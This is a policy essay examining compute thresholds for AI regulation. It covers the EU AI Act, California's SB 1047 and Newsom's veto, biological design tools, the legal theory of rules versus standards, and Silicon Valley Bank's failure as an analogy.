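Heim and Koessler's fifth claim is that a compute threshold is hard to evade without weakening the model. With a given training method, a developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold gets a less capable model, and presumably a less dangerous one. A capability test is easier to cheat, because a developer can make a model do badly on the test while keeping the underlying ability. Heim and Koessler regard compute savings from better training methods as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That distinction matters less to a regulator than they suggest, because a dangerous model below the threshold is equally dangerous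 in either case. The Commission's guidelines also leave a gap for distillation, which further weakens the claim.

Training costs also rise with compute, so a high enough threshold leaves out start-ups and universities. It will leave out fewer of them as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^25 run at about $7 million and cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that trend has held, the same run cost about half as much by the summer of 2026.

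They also conceded that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, at least until developers scaled them up further. The link between compute and capability could weaken if researchers moved away from deep learning, or if pre-training came to matter less for what a model can do, though they expected any such change to be gradual. They were unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for specialised biological tools, which generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models and depend more on the quality of their data. They would not use compute at all for problems such as copyright infringement or discrimination, which can arise with models of any size.

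Heim and Koessler also rate compute against its rivals. Their ratings are first-pass judgements, not measurements, but they show where the argument rests.

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Available before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Tests of capabilities | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
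| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

Compute is a worse measure of what regulators ultimately care about than risk estimates, and a slightly worse one than capability tests. It still comes out ahead overall because a regulator can use it early, cheaply and on every model. Heim and Koessler themselves say that compute is only loosely connected to danger, so showing this doesn't refute them. A critic would have to show that the connection is too loose even for deciding which models to examine, or that another measure would be better for that purpose.

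Because of the same trade-off, they mainly recommend that cruder measures carry lighter and more provisional duties. Compute should trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results should determine which safeguards the law requires. They allow for a few precautionary safeguards in the meantime, as long as developers can drop any that prove unnecessary. Other regulators already work in two steps. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a certain level, and investigates further only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks to society.

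Heim and Koessler judged that the AI Act mostly fits this pattern. It departs from it by requiring developers of models above 10^25 to reduce risks and secure their models straight away, which goes further than closer scrutiny. They hoped that the codes of practice, which set out how developers can comply, would adjust these measures to each model's evaluation results. Until the Commission accepts a rebuttal, though, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has substantial obligations.

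### The arithmetic of a two-stage test

An example shows how much a second stage can do. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a compute threshold flags 30 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Below the threshold | 2 | 968 | 970 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The threshold is very useful for deciding which models to test, even though 22 of the 30 it flags are harmless and a critic could fairly call those errors. About 27% of the models above the threshold are dangerous, compared with 1% of all models and 0.2% of those below it. A regulator with the staff to test 30 models would find 8 dangerous ones by testing those above the threshold, but would usually find none by picking 30 at random.

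If every flagged model then underwent a perfect test, the 22 harmless models would be cleared and the 8 dangerous ones would stay under regulation. The only remaining burdens of over-inclusion would be the cost of testing and whatever the developers had to do while they waited. But nobody would test the 2 dangerous models below the threshold, so even a perfect test wouldn't find them.

If the threshold flags a share *s* of the dangerous models and the test recognises a share *t* of those, the law catches *s* × *t* of all dangerous models. Here that is 0.8 × 1, or 80%. If the test recognised only 90% of the dangerous models it examined, the law would catch 72%. A second stage can therefore never raise the share of dangerous models caught above what the threshold flagged, and an imperfect one lowers it. The second stage also reduces the number of harmless models regulated. The threshold flags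 22 of 990, and if the test wrongly keeps one in ten of those, only about two remain regulated.

Defenders can reply that lawmakers could reduce under-inclusion by lowering the threshold, provided a second stage keeps the burden of mistakenly flagging a harmless model small. If a lower threshold flagged 100 models and caught 9 of the dangerous ones, the regulator would have to run 70 more tests to find one more dangerous model. That could well be worth it if the harm were severe enough. Finding both of the missed dangerous models by testing every model would take 970 more tests.

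However, this only helps with dangerous models slightly below the threshold. A drug-design tool such as MegaSyn may need too little compute for any practical threshold to reach it. It also matters which dangerous models the threshold misses. If danger rises steeply with compute, the 2 missed models are probably the least harmful of the 10. Heim and Koessler rely on a similar assumption when they argue that models below a threshold are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. The example can't show whether they are right, because it counts all dangerous models equally.

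The answer to over-inclusion is much stronger, but it works only for laws with a second stage, in which somebody examines the individual model and can change what its developer has to do. A flat ban on training above 10^24 operations has no such stage, so calling the threshold a filter wouldn't help the developers of harmless models above it. Biden's order is a less clear case, because it set out no procedure for acting on the test results that companies reported. Its better defence was that filing a report is a light burden, which doesn't depend on a later stage correcting the threshold's mistakes.

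The second stage also depends on the Commission's powers and staff. The Commission has been able to rule on rebuttals and designate models since August 2025, but its powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines began only on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Days earlier, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Even Kumar and Manning's lowest projection for the end of 2028 would mean about three models above the threshold per staff member.

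The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) was describing criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Testing methods are also immature. The Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that outside evaluators might at first use inconsistent methods, and its *Call for participants* for a workshop asked experts to advise the AI Office on evaluating models with systemic risk. If officials take a year to consider a rebuttal, the threshold is a fixed rule for the developer during that year.

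### Designating models below the threshold

The Act addresses under-inclusion by letting the Commission designate models that fall below the threshold. In the example, the Commission could bring the 2 missed models under regulation without lowering the threshold for the other 968. The criteria for designation also include the number of users, so the Commission could designate a popular model trained with modest compute. This partly addresses Hooker and Jernite's complaint that compute thresholds overlook the products people already use.

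But the Commission has to find the 2 models among the 970 below 10^25, whereas developers above the threshold have to come forward or risk a fine. The Commission can ask for technical documents and run its own evaluations, and the scientific panel can alert it to a suspicious model. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare those documents for the Commission unless the model has systemic risk. Outsiders can download and test such a model, which partly makes up for the missing documents, but a regulator with a small staff would still need a reason to examine that model over the others.

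Designation also applies only to general-purpose models, so a tool like MegaSyn would fall outside this part of the Act however dangerous it was. Heim and Koessler leave such cases to other laws, which is reasonable if those laws exist and are enforced.

Designation's most serious weakness is timing. A developer that expects to cross 10^25 has to notify the Commission before training is complete, and its duties don't depend on anyone noticing that the model is dangerous. Under designation, the extra duties begin only when the Commission tells the developer of its decision, and the evidence for that decision will often come from people using the model. The Commission can still require changes to a model that runs on the developer's own servers, or have it withdrawn from the market, but if the developer has released the weights, people may already have copies that the Commission can't recall.

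## Senate Bill 1047 and Governor Newsom's veto: are small models as dangerous as large ones?

California's Senate Bill 1047 used the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations, but would have imposed far heavier duties. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, and the Legislature passed it at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, partly because he thought smaller models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

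### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a new "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, at average cloud prices when training began. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

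By Clark's arithmetic, the bill's compute and cost thresholds for a new model were nearly equivalent in 2024. They would soon have diverged, because the cost threshold would have risen only with inflation while computing kept getting cheaper. At the rate of improvement that Heim and Koessler cite, a training run that cost $100 million when Newsom received the bill would cost about $50 million by late 2026, and the law would no longer cover it. The cost threshold would therefore have limited the number of covered companies as the law aged, but it would also have let developers train steadily larger models without taking on any duties.

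From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have revised the bill's compute thresholds every year, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the reasons in its analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). It thought that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day cause serious harm, and that models trained with 10^26 might "end up being completely harmless".

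However, the agency could not change the dollar figures. By Clark's method, a run costs $100 million only once it reaches roughly 10^26 operations, so lowering the operations figure would have brought in almost no additional models. The agency could therefore have narrowed the law much more easily than it could have widened it. The committee recognized part of this problem, noting that the Legislature might have to change the cost figure if a 10^26-operation run became cheaper than $100 million and such models proved dangerous.

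As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) also covered models trained with less compute if they were likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations. That clause was vague, but it would have covered a cheap general-purpose model that matched an expensive one. The clause was still in the bill when the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* analysed it that spring, but was gone by early June. By then the bill also included the $100 million condition, which Wiener said he added to avoid covering start-ups.

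| | As introduced, February 2024 | After the Assembly committee, June 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models | More than 10^26 operations, or similar benchmark performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Same as in June |
| Fine-tuned models | Mostly exempt | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
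| Exit for a harmless model | Yes, if the developer certified it | None | None |

### What the developer of a covered model had to do

Before training the model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety protocol with any sensitive parts removed. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime.

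Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause such harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. It would also have had to get an independent audit every year from 2026 and report any safety incident within 72 hours. Wiener told Mission Local (2026) that he believed the bill would have covered an intrusion by OpenAI's agents that summer.

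The fines also depended on training compute. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, the maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or about $10 million for the cheapest covered model. For later violations, the maximum was 30%.

Only one of these duties, the ban on release, depended on an assessment of the individual model as well as on the threshold. A developer could sell a model trained with 10^27 operations if its risks were reasonable. The other duties applied to every model above the threshold, so a developer whose tests found nothing dangerous still needed a shutdown capability, a protocol and an annual audit.

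The original version of the bill, from February, worked more like a screening filter. A developer could avoid most of the duties by certifying that its model had no hazardous capability and wasn't close to having one. It could certify this before training if it expected the model to score below one already known to be harmless, or after training if tests supported the claim. This was a weaker check than the European Commission's review because developers judged their own models.

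The California Chamber of Commerce called this exemption a catch-22, because a developer would have to certify a model before training it but could test it only afterwards. This overstated the problem with the February text, which also let a developer train the model under precautions, test it, and then claim the exemption. The Assembly committee removed the exemption anyway, citing the Chamber's complaint as one reason and adding that the bill assumed that models "are inherently risky above a certain compute threshold". The committee also remarked that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. Without the exemption, the developer of a harmless model could get relief only if the agency raised the threshold for everyone.

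### Newsom's objections

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he thought the bill applied to the wrong models. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it targeted.

If Newsom was right about small models, California needed a law that covered more of them, but much of the organised opposition wanted one that covered fewer. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator complained that the bill would burden start-ups, the companies most likely to train small models. After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office published *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, which includes a complaint that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

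Both criticisms can be true of the same law, but a lawmaker who believed them would want to replace the test with a better one. Newsom contrasted counting computations with evaluating a system's "actual risks", but he didn't propose a way to assess the risks of thousands of small models. After the veto, the bill's duties applied to neither large models nor small ones. Anthony Aguirre, who had campaigned for the bill, told ABC News shortly before the veto that it was legitimate to criticise thresholds for not capturing exactly what regulators want, but that this was a poor argument for doing nothing.

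To justify vetoing the bill because it misses some dangerous models, Newsom needed to show that a partial law would be worse than none. He argued that by focusing on the largest models the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He offered no evidence for this, and the same could be said of almost any safety law, since few cover every source of a danger. In the same message, he took credit for signing more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, each of which presumably did not address other risks. Wiener had already answered a similar complaint from Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress, in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), explaining that California's legislators usually take up such proposals one at a time and rarely expect one bill to resolve every part of a problem.

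The bill would also have done slightly more about smaller models than Newsom's veto message suggests. It would have barred developers of covered models from punishing employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, including one below the threshold. Employees of companies with no covered model would not have had this protection.

Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Cohere had made a similar point. Rules based on where a model is used make good sense for mistakes in hospitals or discrimination in hiring, because a known organisation chooses to use the model there and can answer for that choice.

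Rules based on the setting in which a model is used work less well for the harms in SB 1047. Somebody who wants help with a weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot, and a thief who steals a model's weights can use them however he likes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that if the law lets developers build dangerous systems and restricts only their use, nobody can enforce the restrictions on users or on the systems themselves. Rules based on the setting would also do little about the small specialised models that worried Newsom, because somebody in an ordinary laboratory could use a drug-design tool to design poisons.

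Newsom's last complaint was that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, a phrase he didn't explain. He added that any framework had to keep pace with the technology, but didn't mention that the bill provided for yearly revisions. He could have made a stronger case by discussing those revisions, because the agency could have done little to widen the law.

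### Biological models far below the threshold

Newsom did not name a dangerous small model. The best candidates are in biology, where researchers train models on proteins, DNA or drug-like molecules instead of ordinary text.

EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 model handles the sequence, structure and function of proteins together and can generate new proteins. It has 98 billion parameters and took more than 10^24 operations to train, which the company believed was a record for biology. Evo 2, described in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), was trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. It can predict the effects of mutations and generate new DNA, up to the length of a genome. The larger version has 40 billion parameters, so the standard formula gives an estimate of about 2.2 × 10^24 operations for its training.

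Evo 2 used about one forty-fifth of the training compute set as SB 1047's threshold, and ESM3 about a hundredth. Older tools used far less. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) calculates that RoseTTAFold, a popular program for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed eight chips for four weeks. That is at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations, for about $10,000. A general threshold low enough to include RoseTTAFold would be about 270,000 times lower than California's and would cover practically every language model now in use. The paper reasonably concludes that controlling compute is an impractical way to prevent the misuse of such tools.

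Compute also predicts a model's abilities less well in biology than in language. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, found that progress seemed to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on compute. Epoch suspected that compute mattered even less for abilities open to misuse. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, describes the gains from scale in biology as modest or inconsistent.

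Some evidence suggests that size does matter, even for protein models. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that a family of these models captured predictably more information about protein structure as training compute rose, though capturing more of this information doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous.

Evo 2's developers deliberately left viruses that infect human cells out of its training data. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this made the model worse at working with human viruses. Another developer could have included those sequences and produced a more worrying model with the same number of operations, and no compute threshold would distinguish the two.

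But leaving data out is a fragile safeguard. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study showing that filtering the training data isn't enough to stop people from fine-tuning a model for harmful purposes. Few developers have tried even this. Epoch found documented safeguards for 95% of the leading language models in its survey but for only 1.4% of the other models. Developers reported testing only 2.3% of all the models for dangerous abilities, so nobody can say with much confidence how many of the rest are harmless.

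This is good evidence that some small models deserve attention, but weaker evidence that they are "equally or even more dangerous" than the models SB 1047 was meant for. None of these sources describes anyone using a biological model to cause harm. MegaSyn's thousands of toxic compounds were designs on a computer that someone would still have had to make, and a laboratory has to turn a generated gene into physical DNA. Newsom was also comparing two unknowns, because no public model had crossed 10^26 when he wrote.

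Lawmakers can deal with biological models separately. Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 for them, which ESM3 and Evo 2 would both exceed but RoseTTAFold would not. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) instead proposes restricting access to the few kinds of pathogen data most useful for causing harm and leaving the rest open. It argues that AI is becoming easier for anyone to use, whereas producing new biological data still takes money and expertise. Either measure could have accompanied SB 1047 without any change to its 10^26 threshold.

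Simply waiting for biological models to reach the general threshold would be less sensible. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train the largest protein language models was growing 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about three and a half years. In a later survey, Epoch AI still found that the largest biological training runs used about a hundredth as much compute as those for leading general models.

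### What size can still tell a regulator

One good example is enough to show that some small models are dangerous. The much stronger claim that size doesn't help predict danger is true only if small models are dangerous about as often as large ones.

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 8 of the 30 above the threshold were dangerous, as were 2 of the 970 below it. Size would be useless as a guide only if the share of dangerous models were the same on both sides, which would take about 259 dangerous models below the threshold instead of 2. The figures are invented, but whatever the real ones are, a critic who lists worrying small models still has to compare the two shares.

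Transformer gives a reason to expect large general-purpose models to be more dangerous than small ones. The article focuses on "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models don't have yet but may soon acquire, such as giving an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon. The leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, and companies planned to keep increasing it. New dangerous abilities will therefore probably appear first in the largest models, and a regulator who tests those has the best chance of finding them early. If a whole generation proves harmless, the regulator can raise the threshold.

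This argument is about which models acquire an ability first. Cheaper models may acquire the same ability a year or two later, and the article deliberately leaves open whether thresholds should then fall. The argument barely applies to protein tools such as RoseTTAFold, which do one job and don't follow the progress of language models. The cheap but capable general models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released within months of the veto are a harder test of the argument than any protein model.

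Large models are also a sensible place to look because they are broad. A capable general model might help with several of the harms in SB 1047, whereas a protein model can't attack a power grid. A general model can also operate specialised tools on a user's behalf, and Epoch's survey includes research agents that do this. SB 1047 treated giving a model access to tools as a modification, and required developers to explain how their tests dealt with the risks of modifications. A developer would therefore have had to consider what its large model could do with a small biological one, although the law still wouldn't have covered a trained biologist who used the small model directly.

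Wiener defended the threshold mainly by pointing to the models it left out. Y Combinator had objected that 10^26 might not reflect the capabilities or risks of future models. Wiener replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that all publicly released models were below that figure and had been tested for highly hazardous abilities, and that current evidence showed that many of them "lack the ability to cause critical harm". The threshold spared their developers from safety tests that would probably find nothing.

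This is a better justification than the executive order ever received, because it rests on test results. The tests were a reason to leave out the general models of mid-2024, but they couldn't show that models above 10^26 would be dangerous, or that a model trained later with 5 × 10^25 operations would be safe. Six weeks later, in his letter to Lofgren, Wiener cited reports that the leading models were rapidly approaching a dangerous level of ability in biology. If those reports were right, a modest improvement in training methods might have been enough to produce a dangerous model below his threshold.

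### Whether a threshold protects small developers

Transformer's article also argues that small companies would suffer most if governments dropped compute thresholds. If a regulator judged every model by its actual risks, someone would have to test each new model for dangerous abilities, which is slow and expensive. Google can afford that, but many start-ups can't. The regulator could spare them the tests by waiting to see how many people use a model or what harm it does, but would then learn of a dangerous model only after its release.

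Universities produced most of the 1,196 biology models in Epoch's survey, and well over a thousand of the models had no reported test for dangerous abilities. If legislators had taken Newsom's worry about small specialised models literally and required such tests for all of them, nearly every academic group in the field would have had new work to do, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed no requirements on these groups.

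But the argument in Transformer's article works only against people who want to replace thresholds with universal testing. It doesn't answer investors who would prefer that the state leave developers alone, because having no law at all, which is what the veto left in place, is cheaper still for a start-up. A narrow rule on pathogen data would also cost most small developers nothing.

Those investors denied that the threshold protected start-ups. In its letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Andreessen Horowitz called the bill's thresholds "arbitrary and shifting". It noted that several AI start-ups, including some it had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Those start-ups would not necessarily have met the cost condition, which counted only the computing used to train a single model.

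The letter also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number of models the bill covered would at least triple within a year. The letter misread the bill, which applied the 3 × 10^25 figure only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Developers had trained these three models from scratch with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The firm had a better point about companies that build on other people's models. At the time, the bill had no cost condition for fine-tuning, and the firm argued in its letter that anyone who modified a covered model in any way might fall under the law. The final version added the $10 million condition. On 15 August, following advice from industry, Wiener also removed the perjury penalty and a proposed new regulator, as Bustamante (2024) reports in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. The cost condition probably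 changed little at 2024 prices, because 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning would have cost more than $20 million by Clark's method.

Very little fine-tuning comes near that amount. The Assembly committee cited OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. It compared this with a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for the original training of GPT-4, about 65 million times as many. The high threshold protected small companies that adapt large models, but it also let a company change a model's behaviour considerably without becoming responsible for it. The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee the safety of a model that others could alter so much.

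Andreessen Horowitz compared the threshold to the American export controls of the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by a speed that any modern smartphone exceeds. A fixed number of operations could become outdated in the same way. But SB 1047 also had a cost condition, which falling prices would have made harder to meet each year, so the law was more likely to cover too few models than too many start-ups. A year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's narrower successor bill, SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

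## Bank-size limits and the legal theory of fixed rules and flexible standards

In his veto message, Newsom contrasted counting computations with assessing an AI system's actual risks. Lawyers have long debated this kind of choice as one between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because legislators choose the number in advance and a police officer only has to measure the car's speed. An instruction to drive safely is a standard, because the officer has to judge whether the driver was going too fast for the road and the weather. A compute threshold is a rule, and a duty to take reasonable care is a standard.

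Legal theory can explain the strengths of fixed rules and flexible standards, but not how a size threshold works in practice. American banking law provides some evidence of that. Congress used size to decide which banks needed stricter supervision and later raised the threshold fivefold. A bank below the new threshold collapsed in 2023.

### Why every rule gets some cases wrong

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, defined a rule as a generalisation that officials follow even where it fails to serve its purpose. One of his examples is a minimum driving age of sixteen. If officials could license a mature fifteen-year-old and refuse an immature adult whenever they thought that better, the age would be only a rule of thumb rather than a rule in his sense.

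On this account, a well-drafted rule can still give wrong results. Schauer adds that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly can fail in a situation its drafters didn't imagine. DeCew, reviewing the book in which Schauer developed these ideas, reports his view that over-inclusive and under-inclusive rules are not defective. A counterexample only raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

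Counterexamples such as MegaSyn alone show only that a compute threshold, like any rule, gets some cases wrong. But Schauer's argument doesn't justify a bad rule. A law that barred anyone born on a Tuesday from driving would also be over-inclusive and under-inclusive, and nobody would accept the excuse that all rules are. An age limit is better because age has some connection with how people drive. Schauer therefore has an answer to critics who say that 10^26 gives some wrong results, but not to those who say that compute has almost nothing to do with danger.

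### What each form costs

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the costs of the two forms. A rule usually costs more to create because lawmakers have to work out its content in advance. A standard usually costs more to use because people have to work out what it requires before they act, and a court or regulator may have to do so again afterwards.

Suppose a rule costs 100 units to write and 1 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 to apply. After *n* uses:

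cost of the rule = 100 + *n*

cost of the standard = 20 + 5*n*

| Uses | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 45 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 50 | 150 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5,020 |

Suppose a fixed rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time it is applied, while a flexible standard costs 20 to write and 5 each time. The rule is cheaper after 20 uses, so a country with millions of drivers should have speed limits. AI looks like the opposite case, because a law may cover only a few models a year and lawmakers have to keep revising the compute threshold. If the law covers ten models a year and lawmakers rewrite the rule annually at the full cost of 100, the rule costs 550 over five years and the standard costs 270. The law would have to cover about 25 models a year for the rule to save money.

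That calculation overstates the cost of compute thresholds, because changing one number should cost less than writing a law, at least if an agency can do it without new legislation. If each rewrite costs 20, the rule costs 230 over five years, slightly less than the standard.

More importantly, developers of exempt models also use the threshold, to find out whether the law applies to them. Epoch's survey of biology models alone listed 1,196. If the developer of each model had to check a count of operations, the total cost would be 1,296. If each had to judge whether its model was dangerous enough to regulate, the total would be 6,000. The law's duties are applied much less often, because only the few companies above the threshold have to carry them out. Kaplow's reasoning therefore supports a rule for deciding which developers the law covers and, while they are few, a standard for what those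 developers must do. SB 1047 combined the two, with a threshold in operations and a duty to take reasonable care.

The example leaves out the cost of mistakes. Each use of the rule saves 4 units, so if the rule's errors cost 2 units more per use than the standard's, the break-even point rises from 20 uses to 40. If they cost 4 units more, the rule never becomes cheaper. Nobody has measured this difference for AI, and much of the dispute over whether compute is a good enough proxy is about how large it is. Standards also lead to mistakes, and Kaplow argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can cheaply find out in advance what it requires.

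Kaplow also separates when lawmakers settle a law's content from how detailed that content is. A rule can have many conditions, so lawmakers who find 10^26 too crude can add a second test, as California did with its $100 million condition, instead of leaving the decision to an official. Each added condition makes the rule take more work to write and apply.

### Notice, equal treatment and limits on officials

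A compute threshold gives developers notice of their duties before training starts, which a capability test can't do. It also imposes the same duties on developers who use the same amount of training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that evaluators who use different methods to test capabilities can reach different conclusions about the same model, and that a small difference between those conclusions could decide whether the law covers it.

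Schauer thinks people often overstate the case for rules based on certainty and predictability, and he puts more weight on how rules divide power. An officer enforcing a 55 mph speed limit can measure speeds and write tickets but can't decide what speed is unlawful or whom to excuse. An officer told only to ensure safe driving can decide both. This matters for AI because so few companies train the largest models. An official who could freely decide which models were risky enough to regulate would in effect be choosing which companies to regulate, and could go easy on a favoured one or punish a critic of the government. A strict threshold prevents that, but it also stops a well-meaning official from acting on a worrying model below the line.

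A compute threshold is also cheaper to enforce. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so a regulator could check a developer's reported compute against its invoices. To decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, the regulator would need experts to assess its tests and safeguards.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, directed the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for companies that owned banks and had at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply the stricter standards to companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve used this discretion to sort large banks into four categories by their assets and other indicators, such as foreign business and short-term borrowing. It gave the mildest requirements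 to banks that had just passed $100 billion.

Silicon Valley Bank, which mostly served technology and life-science companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Its parent company had about $212 billion in assets when the bank failed, more than 98% of them in the bank. The bank's deposits were mostly uninsured, and it had invested them in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. California's bank regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

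In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve compared the requirements the bank faced with those it would have faced if the earlier rules had stayed in place.

| | Rules in force in March 2023 | Earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Closer supervision begins at | $100 billion in assets | $50 billion in assets |
| First stress test by the Federal Reserve | 2024 | 2020 |
| Standard requirement to hold enough easily sold assets for 30 days of heavy withdrawals | Not yet in force for this bank | In force; the bank would have been about $8 billion short in December 2022 |
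| Paper losses on securities available for sale | Not counted in the bank's capital | Counted; they would have cut its capital by $1.9 billion |

The older requirements on easily sold assets and paper losses applied to companies with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, not to all companies above $50 billion. The bank's parent had passed the foreign exposure threshold in 2020, so the older rules would have covered the bank, but partly by luck, since the review doesn't list foreign exposure among the causes of the failure. The Federal Reserve also notes that the company might have managed its size and foreign exposure to stay below the thresholds, much as Kaushik expected AI companies to do with 10^26.

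It is also unclear whether stricter rules would have saved the bank. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's concession that higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", though they would probably have made the bank more resilient. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the credit limit in the stricter rules covers exposure to a single business, not to a whole industry such as technology. It also notes that risk-management requirements still applied from $50 billion, yet the bank's parent reportedly had no permanent chief risk officer from April 2022 to January 2023.

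Even so, the case shows the limits of proxies. A bank's size can indicate how much damage its failure might do, but not whether its depositors all know one another and may leave together. Measures closer to the actual risk also misled the supervisors. Silicon Valley Bank looked fairly safe by a common measure of stable funding, the ratio of core deposits to assets, although its deposits were concentrated in large uninsured accounts. When the bank failed its own stress tests, its managers switched to less cautious assumptions, which hid some of the risk. AI developers would probably face similar temptations if regulators replaced compute thresholds with tests that developers run on themselves.

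The case is even more useful as evidence about discretion, because officials often had the information they needed but were slow to act on it. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In November 2021 examiners identified basic weaknesses in how it planned for withdrawals, but they still rated it satisfactory in that area the following August. They then spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. According to the Federal Reserve, staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. They also didn't want to appear to be applying large-bank standards to smaller banks. The size thresholds discouraged officials from using judgement even where the law allowed it.

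Officials disagreed about how much the change in the thresholds mattered. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the Federal Reserve's inspector general blamed the change for weaker supervision only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and criticized the supervisory staff more. If the inspector general was right, the failure reflects less on the threshold than on the people who were supposed to make up for its gaps. The Federal Reserve itself warns that the causes of a single event are hard to separate.

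For compute thresholds, the closest parallel is a proposal to raise the cutoff and rely on officials to identify dangerous models below it. This would spare most developers while still letting officials regulate the exceptions. Silicon Valley Bank is a reason to doubt that officials would use such a power promptly, even with staff assigned to the case and regular access to the company's figures.

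### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Bank assets grow much more slowly than training compute. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking sector's assets rose by 37%. Epoch found that AI training compute was doubling every six months, a pace that would increase it about 4,000-fold in six years. A threshold based on bank assets can therefore stay roughly where lawmakers intended for a decade, while one based on compute may be outdated within two years.

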